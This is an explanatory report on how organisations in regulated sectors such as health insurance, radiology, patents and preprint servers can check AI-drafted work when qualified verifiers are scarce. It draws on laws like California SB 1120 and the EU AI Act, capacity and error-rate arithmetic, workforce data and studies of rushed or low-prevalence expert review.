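# Checking AI output in regulated sectors when qualified experts are scarce

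## Why some AI output needs an expert's approval

In a regulated sector, such as medicine, law, auditing, finance or aviation, a public authority decides who may practise, sets standards for the work, and can punish or exclude people who fall short of them. The law or the profession's own rules reserve certain acts for licence holders. Only a doctor or another authorised prescriber can sign a prescription. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, usually has to sign the imaging report that other doctors will act on. People can generally represent themselves in court, but a filing for somebody else needs a lawyer's signature. An auditor signs an opinion on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture, and an authorised engineer must certify maintenance work before an aircraft returns to service.

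Some work is reserved for licensed experts because the people who depend on it can seldom judge its quality. A patient cannot tell a good reading of a scan from a bad one, and may learn of a mistake only after it has caused harm. Often the person at risk did not choose the expert. Investors, for example, rely on an audit opinion that the company paid for. Licensing requires examinations and supervised practice to establish competence in advance, and the threat of losing the licence gives its holder a reason to refuse to sign bad work. But training takes years, so few people hold licences.

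AI systems can now draft most of these documents in minutes, but a draft has no standing until a verifier adopts it. A verifier is someone qualified, and licensed where the law requires it, to judge whether a piece of work is fit to be used. The sign-off is the verifier's recorded approval, which accepts responsibility for the work. When drafts arrive faster than verifiers can read them, sign-off becomes the bottleneck.

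### From draft to sign-off

In California, for example, a statute spells out much of the check for health insurance. Before paying for a treatment, a health plan may examine whether it is medically necessary, which is called utilization review. State law already provided for a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to make these decisions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, added rules for plans that use AI. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. In a statement from the California State Senate, the bill's supporters argued that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's history and needs.

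Suppose a doctor asks a health plan to authorise an MRI scan of a patient's spine. The plan's software reads the request and drafts a refusal because the patient has not yet tried six weeks of physiotherapy. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), requires the reviewing clinician to consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The plan's written criteria must also rest on clinical principles. In the record, the clinician may find that the patient finished a course of physiotherapy at another clinic, or has a new weakness in one leg that makes waiting dangerous. Neither problem is visible in the draft, which applies a sound criterion correctly to incomplete facts. The clinician has to read the record to find such problems, and this takes up most of the time needed for a proper check.

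The clinician then decides, and the plan can approve the scan, modify the request or refuse it. If information is missing, or the case needs a specialist's view or further examination, the plan must tell the doctor and the patient what it is waiting for and when it expects to decide. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Whether it may approve care is less clear. The ban does not mention approvals, and another clause lets plan personnel approve requests, but the statute also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician.

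When a health plan refuses a doctor's request, it must write to the patient with a clear explanation of the decision, the criteria it used, the clinical reasons and how to file a grievance. Its letter to the doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so that a doctor who disagrees can call the person who signed off on the refusal.

SB 1120 also requires a plan to decide an ordinary request within five business days, or within 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. The regulator can fine a plan that misses either deadline. The statute sets no minimum time, so a plan that is short of clinicians risks a fine if it decides late but can rush a decision without breaking any time limit. A rushed decision can still breach the duty to review and consider the record, but that breach is much harder for outsiders to detect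 than a missed deadline.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act addresses human review through rules for AI systems. It places duties on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly governs how these systems are designed. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that should raise doubt.

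Under Article 26, a deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses a high-risk system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A junior analyst who can see that a credit decision is wrong but lacks the authority to change it does not meet this standard.

Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed both. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* traces its passage: the European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, the Council of member states followed on 29 June, and publication came on 24 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now shows two dates:

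- 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, access to essential services and the administration of justice;
- 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) for AI in products that other EU safety law covers under Annex I, among which EY names medical devices.

The same package softened a more general duty, which has applied since February 2025, to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organisations now only have to support its development, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the new wording expressly does not oblige them to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 keeps its stricter requirement for competence, but only for high-risk systems, and much reserved work falls outside that class. For example, the justice entry in Annex III covers tools that courts use, so a law firm that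 drafts filings with AI must check them under the rules on lawyers.

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it no longer applies once a human takes a real part in the decision. The practical question is then how much that human has to do.

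This rule may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR through a separate part of the omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a first compromise draft in the Council seems to have dropped this change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position and that talks would begin once Parliament had settled its own. The existing rule applies until those talks produce a law.

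Some Asian legislators have chosen similar language. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports that Malaysia has proposed a right to human review, under which the reviewer would need both the skill and the power to reverse the machine's decision. A Vietnamese law that took effect in March 2026 forbids anyone to block or disable human oversight mechanisms for AI.

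All these rules describe the reviewer, but they rarely specify how many reviewers there should be or how long each should take. One exception is Article 14, which covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a University College London study, analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services and found the same gap. The documents provide for training, guidance and support, but do not establish whether an organisation can get enough staff, time or expertise for a particular check. The study examined written requirements, so some organisations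 may well staff their reviews better than the documents require.

This silence can be defended, because properly checking a prescription has little in common with properly checking a set of accounts, and a legislator who fixed the time for either would probably get it wrong. But it leaves organisations with very wide freedom. UK guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to human reviewers. Yorke tested one version of this idea on 1,200 parliamentary questions that an AI model had sorted by topic, flagging any output with a confidence score below 0.99. Across eight reasonable ways of setting up the same model, the rule would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the questions to a person, or from about 11 to about 490. The score was crude, and in some set-ups it may not have reflected confidence in the final answer at all. Even so, an organisation could adopt the rule in good faith without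 knowing how many reviewers it would need.

### The arithmetic of checking

The law doesn't set the amounts, so they have to be worked out case by case. The last column gives invented figures for a health plan like the one in the MRI example.

| Symbol | Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Volume | Number of outputs that need a check in a period | 1,200 drafts a week |
| L | Time per item | Expert time that one proper check takes | 15 minutes |
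| C | Verification capacity | Expert hours available in the period for checking at the required depth | 150 hours a week |
| p | Error rate | Share of AI outputs that contain an error that matters | 5% |
| q | Coverage | Share of outputs that an expert checks | 50% |
| d | Detection rate | Share of errors in checked outputs that the check finds | 80% |

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review in fields such as patent examination, gives the basic condition as V × L ≤ C, where V × L is the hours the work needs and C is the hours the experts have. The health plan doesn't meet this condition because its 1,200 drafts need 300 hours of review and its clinicians have 150, so they can properly check only half of the drafts.

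The number of errors that get through follows in a few steps. Of the 1,200 drafts, 5% contain an error that matters, which makes 60. If the plan picks the drafts to check at random, about 30 of those errors come before a clinician, who finds 80% of them, or 24. The other 36 reach patients. These are the residual errors, the ones that reach use after checking, and in general their number is

V × p × (1 − q × d).

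The formula assumes that someone corrects every error the check finds and that drafts are chosen for checking at random. If the riskier drafts could be identified, checking those instead would catch more errors in the same number of hours.

Naito uses a shorter version, V × p × (1 − d), in which d falls whenever outputs go unreviewed or reviewers hurry. Keeping coverage and detection separate is better, because an organisation can trade one for the other without anyone noticing. If the plan orders its clinicians to review every draft, they have seven and a half minutes for each. If detection drops to 40% as a result, the residual errors are 60 × (1 − 0.4), again 36, so patients are no safer even though coverage has doubled. SB 1120 creates pressure to make this trade, since the plan may not issue a refusal without a clinician's decision. The extreme case is nominal review, which exists on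 paper but is too fast or shallow to find errors.

Most proposed remedies affect one of these quantities. Routing, also called deferral, means deciding for each output whether to release it or send it to an expert, and which expert to send it to. Triage means sorting outputs by risk so that each class gets a different depth of check. (Naito uses "triage" to mean working out what kind of statement a passage makes before judging it.) Routing and triage both aim to use scarce expert hours on the outputs that contain errors. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a person or body is competent to carry out defined checks. It can increase C by allowing more people to do those checks.

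The error rate and the detection rate are harder to know than the rest, because errors that nobody finds are not recorded. Experts can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of outputs. To estimate the detection rate, an organisation can place known errors, called seeded errors, among real work and measure how often reviewers find them.

### Too few experts, or work that no expert can judge

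The health plan's problem is that its clinicians don't have enough time. A competent clinician with the patient's record can usually tell within fifteen minutes whether a refusal is sound. The plan could check everything properly if it had twice as many clinicians.

Clinicians could not check some kinds of work, however many of them there were. An AI system might write a program so large and strange that no engineer can work out what it will do, or recommend a policy whose effects nobody can trace. In the terms above, no value of L brings d up to an acceptable level. Work of this kind is the usual subject of "scalable oversight", the branch of machine-learning research on how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot reliably evaluate. One of its best-known proposals is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that each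 will expose the flaws in the other's case.

A shortage of experts and a question that no expert can answer need quite different remedies, though people often treat them as one problem because both appear as "humans cannot keep up with AI". Recruiting and training more radiologists helps a hospital clear a backlog of scans, but it doesn't help with a question that no radiologist can answer. A method that lets a layperson supervise a more capable machine would help the hospital too, but if its specialists can already read the scans, it does not have to wait for that method.

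Not every check needs an expert, however. Naito excludes work that a mechanical or formal test can show to be correct, and many documents contain some work of this kind. For example, a program can check whether the cases cited in a court filing exist. A lawyer must judge whether those cases support the argument, and can do so by reading them if there is time.

A single document can also combine claims that need a scarce expert to check with claims that no expert can check from the evidence available. A radiologist can see that an AI-drafted report has overlooked a visible shadow on the lung, but may be unable to tell from the scan alone whether the shadow is cancer. More time with the image will not settle that question, but a biopsy may. In that case, the radiologist can properly certify only that the report describes the scan correctly and recommends the right next test.

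## How the work to be checked outgrows expert hours

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 documents a month and an expert needs six minutes to check each one properly, or 1,000 hours in total. If the organisation's verifiers have only 400 hours a month, V × L is 2.5 times C, and they can fully check 4,000 drafts, or 40%. Suppose also, as at the health plan, that 5% of drafts contain an error that matters and a proper check finds 80% of those errors. If drafts are picked at random, verifiers check about 200 of the 500 drafts with errors and catch 160. The other 340 go into use with their errors uncorrected.

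That count applies if the organisation releases the 6,000 drafts left unchecked each month. If it told its verifiers to review every draft instead, they would have 2.4 minutes for each and would probably miss more errors. It could also hold the unchecked drafts back, but after a year the queue would contain 72,000 drafts, enough to occupy the verifiers for a year and a half. Where the law forbids release without a sign-off, faster checking and delay are the only options.

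Work on scientific publishing describes the same condition. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) multiplies the effort needed to check one piece of research by the number of pieces, and compares the result with the research community's total capacity. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) argue in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* that if staffing stays fixed while authors produce k times as many manuscripts, the time available to check each one falls to roughly 1/k of what it was.

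### Compound growth against steady hiring

If the load stayed at 1,000 hours a month, the organisation could close the gap by recruiting once. Naito examines what happens when the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while recruitment adds a fixed number of hours.

The load, W, is V × L. Its growth rate, g, combines growth in volume with growth in time per item. If volume rises by 20% a year and each check takes 10% longer, the load rises by 32%, because 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. Capacity rises each year by a share, a, of its starting level. The slack, s, is starting capacity divided by starting load, and Naito assumes that the organisation begins with hours to spare, so s is greater than 1. Load catches up with capacity at the time T when

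(1 + g)^T = s × (1 + a × T).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula for the time of exceedance:

T = [ln(s) + ln(1 + a × T)] / ln(1 + g).

T appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved numerically, but it always has exactly one solution. If an organisation starts with twice the hours it needs, adds a tenth of its original capacity every year, and faces load growth of 30% a year, it runs out of hours after about 3.9 years.

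Extra capacity adds little time because the time remaining rises only with the logarithm of capacity. At 30% growth the load doubles every 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3), so an organisation that doubles its experts and then stops hiring gains only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years. With continued hiring, doubling capacity in the example above delays exceedance somewhat longer, by about 3.5 years, because the larger organisation also adds twice as many hours each year. Slowing the growth helps more if an organisation has plenty of slack. With no hiring, a fall in growth from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time remaining, however long that was.

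The organisation with 400 hours already has more work to check than its experts can handle. Suppose it recruits until it has 1,000 hours and can check everything. If recruitment then stops and the load grows by 30% a year, coverage falls back to 40% in three and a half years. To keep up permanently, the organisation would need 30% more qualified people every year.

Naito calls the condition V × L ≤ C an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30% is only an example. The best evidence concerns volume. Naito cites research on more than two million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Each author makes that jump only once, so Naito derives growth of 10% to 27% a year by assuming that adoption spreads over a few years.

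No direct evidence shows whether checks are taking longer. Naito suspects they are, partly because a reviewer who does not know where a passage came from must first work out whether it reports a measurement, an inference or an opinion.

More accurate AI would reduce the errors in each draft, but perhaps not the total number of errors. In one of Naito's examples, a review agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, and harmful approvals rise by 50%. If applications had only doubled, harmful approvals would have stayed the same.

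The model is also limited to work in which errors do serious harm, a person or organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit. Naito explicitly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, reasoning that the institution controls its caseload and better supervision may keep pace. This exclusion matters because many regulated sectors produce their own drafts. The organisation in the example can stop at 4,000 drafts a month if it runs the drafting system itself, whereas a patent office cannot prevent applicants from filing. A health plan is somewhere in between, since it chooses its own software but does not decide how many requests doctors send.

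Where submission is open, volume can grow very fast. arXiv is a public repository of preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and volunteer moderators screen submissions. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions grew by an average of about 10% a year for eight years, then about 40% a year for two. Boboris names AI tools as one of the causes. At 40% a year, doubling the number of moderators would offset about two years of growth.

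Experts spend some of their time checking submissions that turn out to be worthless. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, accept reports of security flaws from the public. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) states that AI-generated reports made up about 20% of submissions in 2025, while the share of all reports that described a real flaw fell to roughly 5%. The maintainers therefore had to read about twenty reports to find a valid one. AI-generated reports cannot fully explain this low rate, because even if all of them were worthless, only about 6% of the other reports were valid.

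### Which work gets an expert

Naito counts hours. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the same shortage as a matter of price. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. A longer delay raises the cost of checking because the verifier remains responsible for an error while it goes undetected. Experienced experts lower this cost because they can often predict how something will turn out.

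Experienced people also charge more. If someone with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the hourly wage, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues think this happens at the frontier of many fields, where wages rise with experience faster than checking time falls.

A deployer pays for the check only if it costs less than the verification budget, the most the deployer is willing to spend. The deployer decides separately whether to automate the task, based on whether the machine is cheaper than a human worker. Some tasks are therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call this set of tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

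In the model, deployers hire experts where failure is expensive for them. They spend more on verification under strict liability or demanding regulation, as in healthcare, financial services and defence. They spend less, and release work unchecked, where harm is spread thinly over many people or enforcement is weak. Even sectors that hire experts cannot add them as fast as computers, so they move from examining everything to sampling and automated tests. Catalini and colleagues also expect the best-paid experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to insure the results.

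These are predictions from theory, and the formula behind them has no term for the time a check takes. If it became clear at once whether a contract was sound, checking it would cost nothing in the model, although a lawyer might need a day to read it. Conversely, a radiologist reads a chest scan in minutes, but a missed tumour may stay hidden for years. An organisation therefore needs L to work out how many verifiers to employ, and something like the formula of Catalini and colleagues to understand why a verifier might refuse to sign or charge a high price for signing.

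When the law requires a licensed expert to make a decision, as with the California health plan's refusals, a tight budget is more likely to lead to rushed checks and queues than to output being openly released unchecked.

Scarcity can also affect whose work gets checked. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a reader who can ignore a paper, trust it or verify it. Verifying is better than ignoring when the expected value of a correct result exceeds the burden of checking, and better than trusting when the expected damage from a wrong result exceeds that burden. Suppose a correct result is worth 100 and a wrong one does damage of 100. If the burden of checking is 10, the reader verifies authors whose chance of being right is between 10% and 90%. If scarce attention raises the burden to 40, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

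The reader then trusts everyone above the range and ignores everyone below it. In peer review, ignoring a paper means rejecting it without sending it to referees. This hurts newcomers who do good work but have no reputation, and it lets errors by established authors pass more easily.

### A measured shortage in radiology

In UK radiology, the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, is growing faster than the workforce of consultants, the senior specialists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, based on returns from the head of every radiology department in the National Health Service (NHS), puts the shortfall of consultants at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. Between 2020 and 2025, complex scans grew by an average of 5.9% a year and the consultant workforce by 3.9%. In the most recent year, scans grew by 9% and the workforce by 4.3%.

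This demand comes from a larger and older population, better scanners and new screening programmes, not from AI. New clinical guidelines also often call for extra scans, and health services adopt them without working out who will read the images. In England, the number of CT scans ordered from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, although attendances per head stayed level.

The average time per scan is probably rising too. Complex scans have increased from 22% of all scans in 2019 to 28% now, and a complex CT scan can take far longer to read than a plain X-ray. Counting radiologists also greatly overstates capacity, because consultants spend only about 48% of their time reporting scans. They spend another 16% in meetings where several specialists discuss patients' treatment, and the hours spent in these meetings have risen by 60% since 2015.

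Because demand and staffing are growing at similar rates, the shortfall is widening slowly. If both keep to their five-year averages, it will reach about 38% in 2030. The Royal College of Radiologists, which also accounts for retirements, forecasts 40%. The trend is gradual compared with the 40% annual growth at arXiv, but the workforce is already a third too small.

It also raises a doubt about Naito's exclusion of fixed medical staffs. A hospital may control its caseload on paper, but its radiologists read whatever scans emergency doctors order or guidelines require. One clinical director complained in the census that managers and other teams make imaging decisions without asking radiology, which then has to "absorb the extra load".

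AI has done little so far to reduce radiologists' workload. Three-quarters of departments use AI, most often to help interpret images. Among those that use it for interpretation, 13% report a lighter workload, 15% report a heavier one, and nearly three-quarters see no change. One radiologist described having to check the AI's reading of stroke scans, often concluding that it was wrong, and then explaining this in the report. Some of these tools were new at the time of the census, so their benefits may not have appeared yet.

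The 32% shortfall also needs careful reading, because the College represents radiologists and campaigns for more posts. The figure is the number of extra staff needed to meet demand within contracted hours. Staff in NHS departments read only 62% of CT scans within those hours. Staff on paid overtime and teleradiology companies, whose radiologists work remotely, read the rest. Overtime, teleradiology and short-term temporary doctors cost £362 million in 2025, which would pay 3,033 consultants, more than the whole shortfall.

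Other figures in the census also suggest that a lack of money limits capacity as much as a lack of people does. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, double the 2024 share. About eleven doctors competed for each first-year training post, up from four in 2013, which suggests that many more people want to become radiologists than the NHS will pay to train.

Yet the £362 million would not put 3,033 new radiologists in hospitals next year, because training takes 5.8 years on average. About three in ten NHS consultants also work part-time for teleradiology companies, so some of the money buys extra hours from the same people. The eventual size of the workforce depends on budgets, but in any given year the number of qualified people limits it.

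The shortage also varies widely, with 22% in London and 50% in the north of Scotland, and 30% in teaching hospitals and 43% in small acute hospitals. Radiologists can't easily stand in for one another, because most specialise in one or two parts of the body. One hospital has only one specialist in muscles and bones to serve 22 orthopaedic surgeons. V × L ≤ C therefore has to hold for each specialism and each place. A national surplus would not help that hospital unless someone elsewhere could read its scans.

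Much of the harm comes from delay. In 2024/25, departments missed the 28-day reporting target for more than a million imaging studies. Seventy-nine percent of clinical directors said they knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages.

### Limiting what comes in

If capacity cannot grow as fast as the workload, an institution can try to limit what people submit. Patent offices have long done this through fees. A patent application contains numbered claims, each defining something that the applicant wants to protect, and an examiner has to compare them with earlier inventions. According to Naito, the European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth, the United States office charges for claims beyond twenty, and Japan's examination fee rises by 4,000 yen per claim.

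The number of claims in a patent application is a reasonable guide to the work of examining it. Naito cites research on more than 200,000 European applications, which found that those with more claims took longer to examine, whatever the outcome. But applicants adapt to fees, so a charge on one feature can move the work into another. After the European office introduced its fees for excess claims in 2008, the number of claims fell while the breadth of protection stayed the same. American fees barely charge for length, and the descriptive part of applications there has been growing for two decades.

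In 2007 the United States office went further and limited applicants to 25 claims as of right, of which only five could be independent claims (those that don't refer to another claim). Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009. An office that wants to limit its workload may therefore find a fee easier to defend than a limit on claims.

arXiv has no fees to raise, and it has tried several other limits in quick succession. In October 2025 it stopped accepting review and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. The Decoder notes that such papers were never officially an accepted type, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. Since January 2026, according to Library Learning Space (2026), first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, where previously an email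 address at a reputable institution was enough. By July, authors who submitted unchecked AI output also risked a year's suspension. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references as an example of the evidence required.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv added a cap of two submissions per person per calendar month, in every subject. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice with AI should be. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that a rejected paper counts towards the cap because it has already taken a moderator's time. The cap applies only to the person who submits, not to co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

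SocArXiv, a similar repository for the social sciences, used a blunter method. Its director, Cohen (2026), reports that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give it time to write a policy. Banning a topic requires little judgment from moderators, but it also excludes good papers.

A cap on submissions limits V but not L. According to 闻乐, the problems arXiv named included "salami papers", in which authors slice one piece of research into several papers. A monthly cap encourages authors to combine these, which moderators presumably welcome. But Naito warns that an applicant who may file only once has every reason to file something longer and denser. AI makes the extra pages easy to produce, so the load can keep growing even if the number of submissions doesn't.

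Naito's own design therefore estimates how much work each submission will take to review. For a patent application, a program counts the claims, pages and cited references and divides each count by the median for past applications in the same field. It raises any result below 1 to 1, then multiplies the results, with weights if some features matter more than others. With equal weights, an application with twice the median number of claims and pages but half the median number of references scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The short reference list does not lower the score because its result of 0.5 is raised to 1. The design avoids judging the invention's merit, because judging it would take examiners' time or, if a machine did it, introduce the machine's errors.

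The design's other main element is a cap on total reviewer time, say 100 hours a week. When the hours run out, unfinished work waits. The cap holds even if the score is badly wrong, because it limits hours actually worked. It protects the depth of each check but doesn't shorten the queue. If the organisation with 400 hours adopted it and still accepted 10,000 drafts a month, the backlog would grow by 600 hours every month. To prevent that, the institution has to limit the work it accepts.

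Anyone whose submission scores too high or exceeds their allowance must therefore give something up before it enters the queue. Naito wants people to give up time rather than money, since a fee high enough to deter a rich company would exclude everyone else. In Naito's example, the submitter waits at an office that checks identity for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a score of eight times the threshold would mean a sixteen-hour wait. Naito offers this only to show that such a system is possible, and does not recommend it as it stands.

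To estimate the benefit, Naito ran a simulation with 100,000 combinations of assumed values. In the median case, load exceeded capacity in year 5 with hiring alone. It also did so in year 5 with a cap that let submissions at most double, and in year 8 with the cap and the score together. The combination lost its advantage in most runs if applicants learned to game the score within about six years, and Naito concedes that AI might help them do so in one or two years.

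The case for a simple cap is stronger. In the simulations, the cap never did worse than hiring alone, as long as running it took no resources from hiring. When checks did not get longer, it kept load within capacity for all thirty simulated years. Nobody has yet tried the design, so these results depend on ranges that Naito chose.

Any such limit delays or excludes people who have done nothing wrong. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap makes the amount of science entering the record each month depend on how many hours volunteer moderators have. A researcher who uses AI to get from a question to a result in days now has to wait until the cap allows another submission. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) rejects the premise that human capacity is fixed and proposes using AI to expand it, for instance by rerunning the code behind a paper's results.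 But according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, automated checks still miss too many serious errors in manuscripts to work as a filter.

Naito replies to the complaint about access that the right to submit doesn't include a right to an immediate answer. Hospitals treat everyone but take the most urgent cases first. Applicants would keep their original filing date, which often decides who owns an invention, so in many cases they would lose only time by waiting. This works less well in court, where people have a legal right to access and to a hearing within a reasonable time. Naito accepts that a cap on each person's filings would be much harder to justify there, and that urgent proceedings would need an exemption.

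Waiting is also harder for some people than others. The same two hours are a greater burden for an applicant who is disabled or lives far from the office, while a company can hire people to wait. If a submission is worth 10,000 to its owner and a stand-in costs 30 an hour, the wait would have to last more than 330 hours to deter it. Naito's best defence is that overloaded institutions ration anyway, by hurrying or by trusting familiar names, as in the model in *AI-Augmented Research*. Outsiders then lose without knowing why, whereas a published limit at least gives them a rule to contest.

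Hospitals cannot limit scans by page count, so they limit intake by vetting requests. The Royal College of Radiologists believes that doctors order too many scans that do not help the patient. Vetting is meant to save radiologists' time, but doing it by hand also uses that time. Radiologists already spend about 10% of their hours advising colleagues and vetting requests. The College therefore wants every NHS hospital to have iRefer, software that helps the referring doctor choose the right scan. This saves radiologists' time, but the software has to weigh the merits of the case, which Naito's design avoids. If its advice is wrong and the doctor follows it, the patient may go without a scan, and no radiologist will be able to notice.

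## What an expert check catches and what it misses

An expert check, like a medical test, catches some problems and misses others. An organisation can measure what share of problems the check catches.

Suppose the AI system that drafts 10,000 documents a month (V) improves, and the share of drafts containing an error that matters (p) falls from 5% to 2%. It now produces V × p = 200 such errors a month. A verifier catches an error only by checking that draft (probability q) and noticing the error (probability d), so V × p × (1 − q × d) errors remain.

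The verifiers still have only 400 hours, enough to check 40% of the drafts properly at six minutes each or skim all of them at 2.4 minutes each.

| Use of the 400 hours | Coverage (q) | Detection (d) | Errors caught | Residual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper check of a random 40% | 40% | 80% | 64 | 136 |
| Skim of everything, if skimming finds 40% of errors | 100% | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| Skim of everything, if skimming finds 20% of errors | 100% | 20% | 40 | 160 |

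Skimming every draft catches more errors than properly checking 40% of them if the skim finds more than 32% of all errors, because the proper check finds 80% of the errors in the drafts it covers. More generally, the number of errors a verifier catches per hour is proportional to d ÷ L, the detection rate divided by the time per item. If most errors are visible at first glance, short checks catch more per hour. If the verifier has to read a patient's record before any error can show up, as in the MRI example, a short check is nearly worthless because it finds nothing in the first few minutes. Many documents contain both kinds of error, so a skim tends to remove the obvious ones and leave those that need the record.

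### What experts do with less time

Some of the best evidence on hurried experts comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which allots examiners a number of hours for each application and cuts that allowance by roughly 10% to 15% with each promotion to a higher pay grade. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners did not simply receive better inventions. Some pay rises leave the hours unchanged, which helped separate the effect of time from that of promotion.

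As patent examiners rose through seven grades and their hours per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and raised fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. The additional patents seem to have been weaker, since their owners had less success with the same inventions at the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application.

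Besides making the examiners erratic, time pressure made them lenient, because American law presumes that an application deserves a patent until the examiner gives reasons against it. An examiner who runs out of time is therefore supposed to grant the patent. Someone checking an AI draft is in a similar position, since approving the draft is usually quicker than explaining what is wrong with it. At the health plan, the draft is a refusal, so the same haste would make clinicians too strict with patients.

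These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much detection falls when examiners have half the time. They imply that examiners with the full allowance refused about a third of applications. If all the lost refusals were justified, examiners with half the time missed between 30% and just under 60% of the bad applications they would otherwise have stopped. That range includes 50%, the point at which skimming and sampling are equally good, so even this large study does not settle which is better. Some of the lost refusals were probably mistaken, in which case detection fell by less.

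In the extreme case, the expert spends almost no time on each decision. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed payment refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. At that pace, one person could sign all 10,000 drafts in three hours and twenty minutes. Nobody can open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short catches none of the errors that only the record reveals.

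### Why rare errors are harder to find

More time doesn't fully solve the problem, because experts also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated baggage for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

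Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at a Boston hospital, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven could be seen on the mammograms.

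The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues reply that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought real patients were at stake. The researchers also could not have raised the frequency to 50% in the clinic without everyone noticing.

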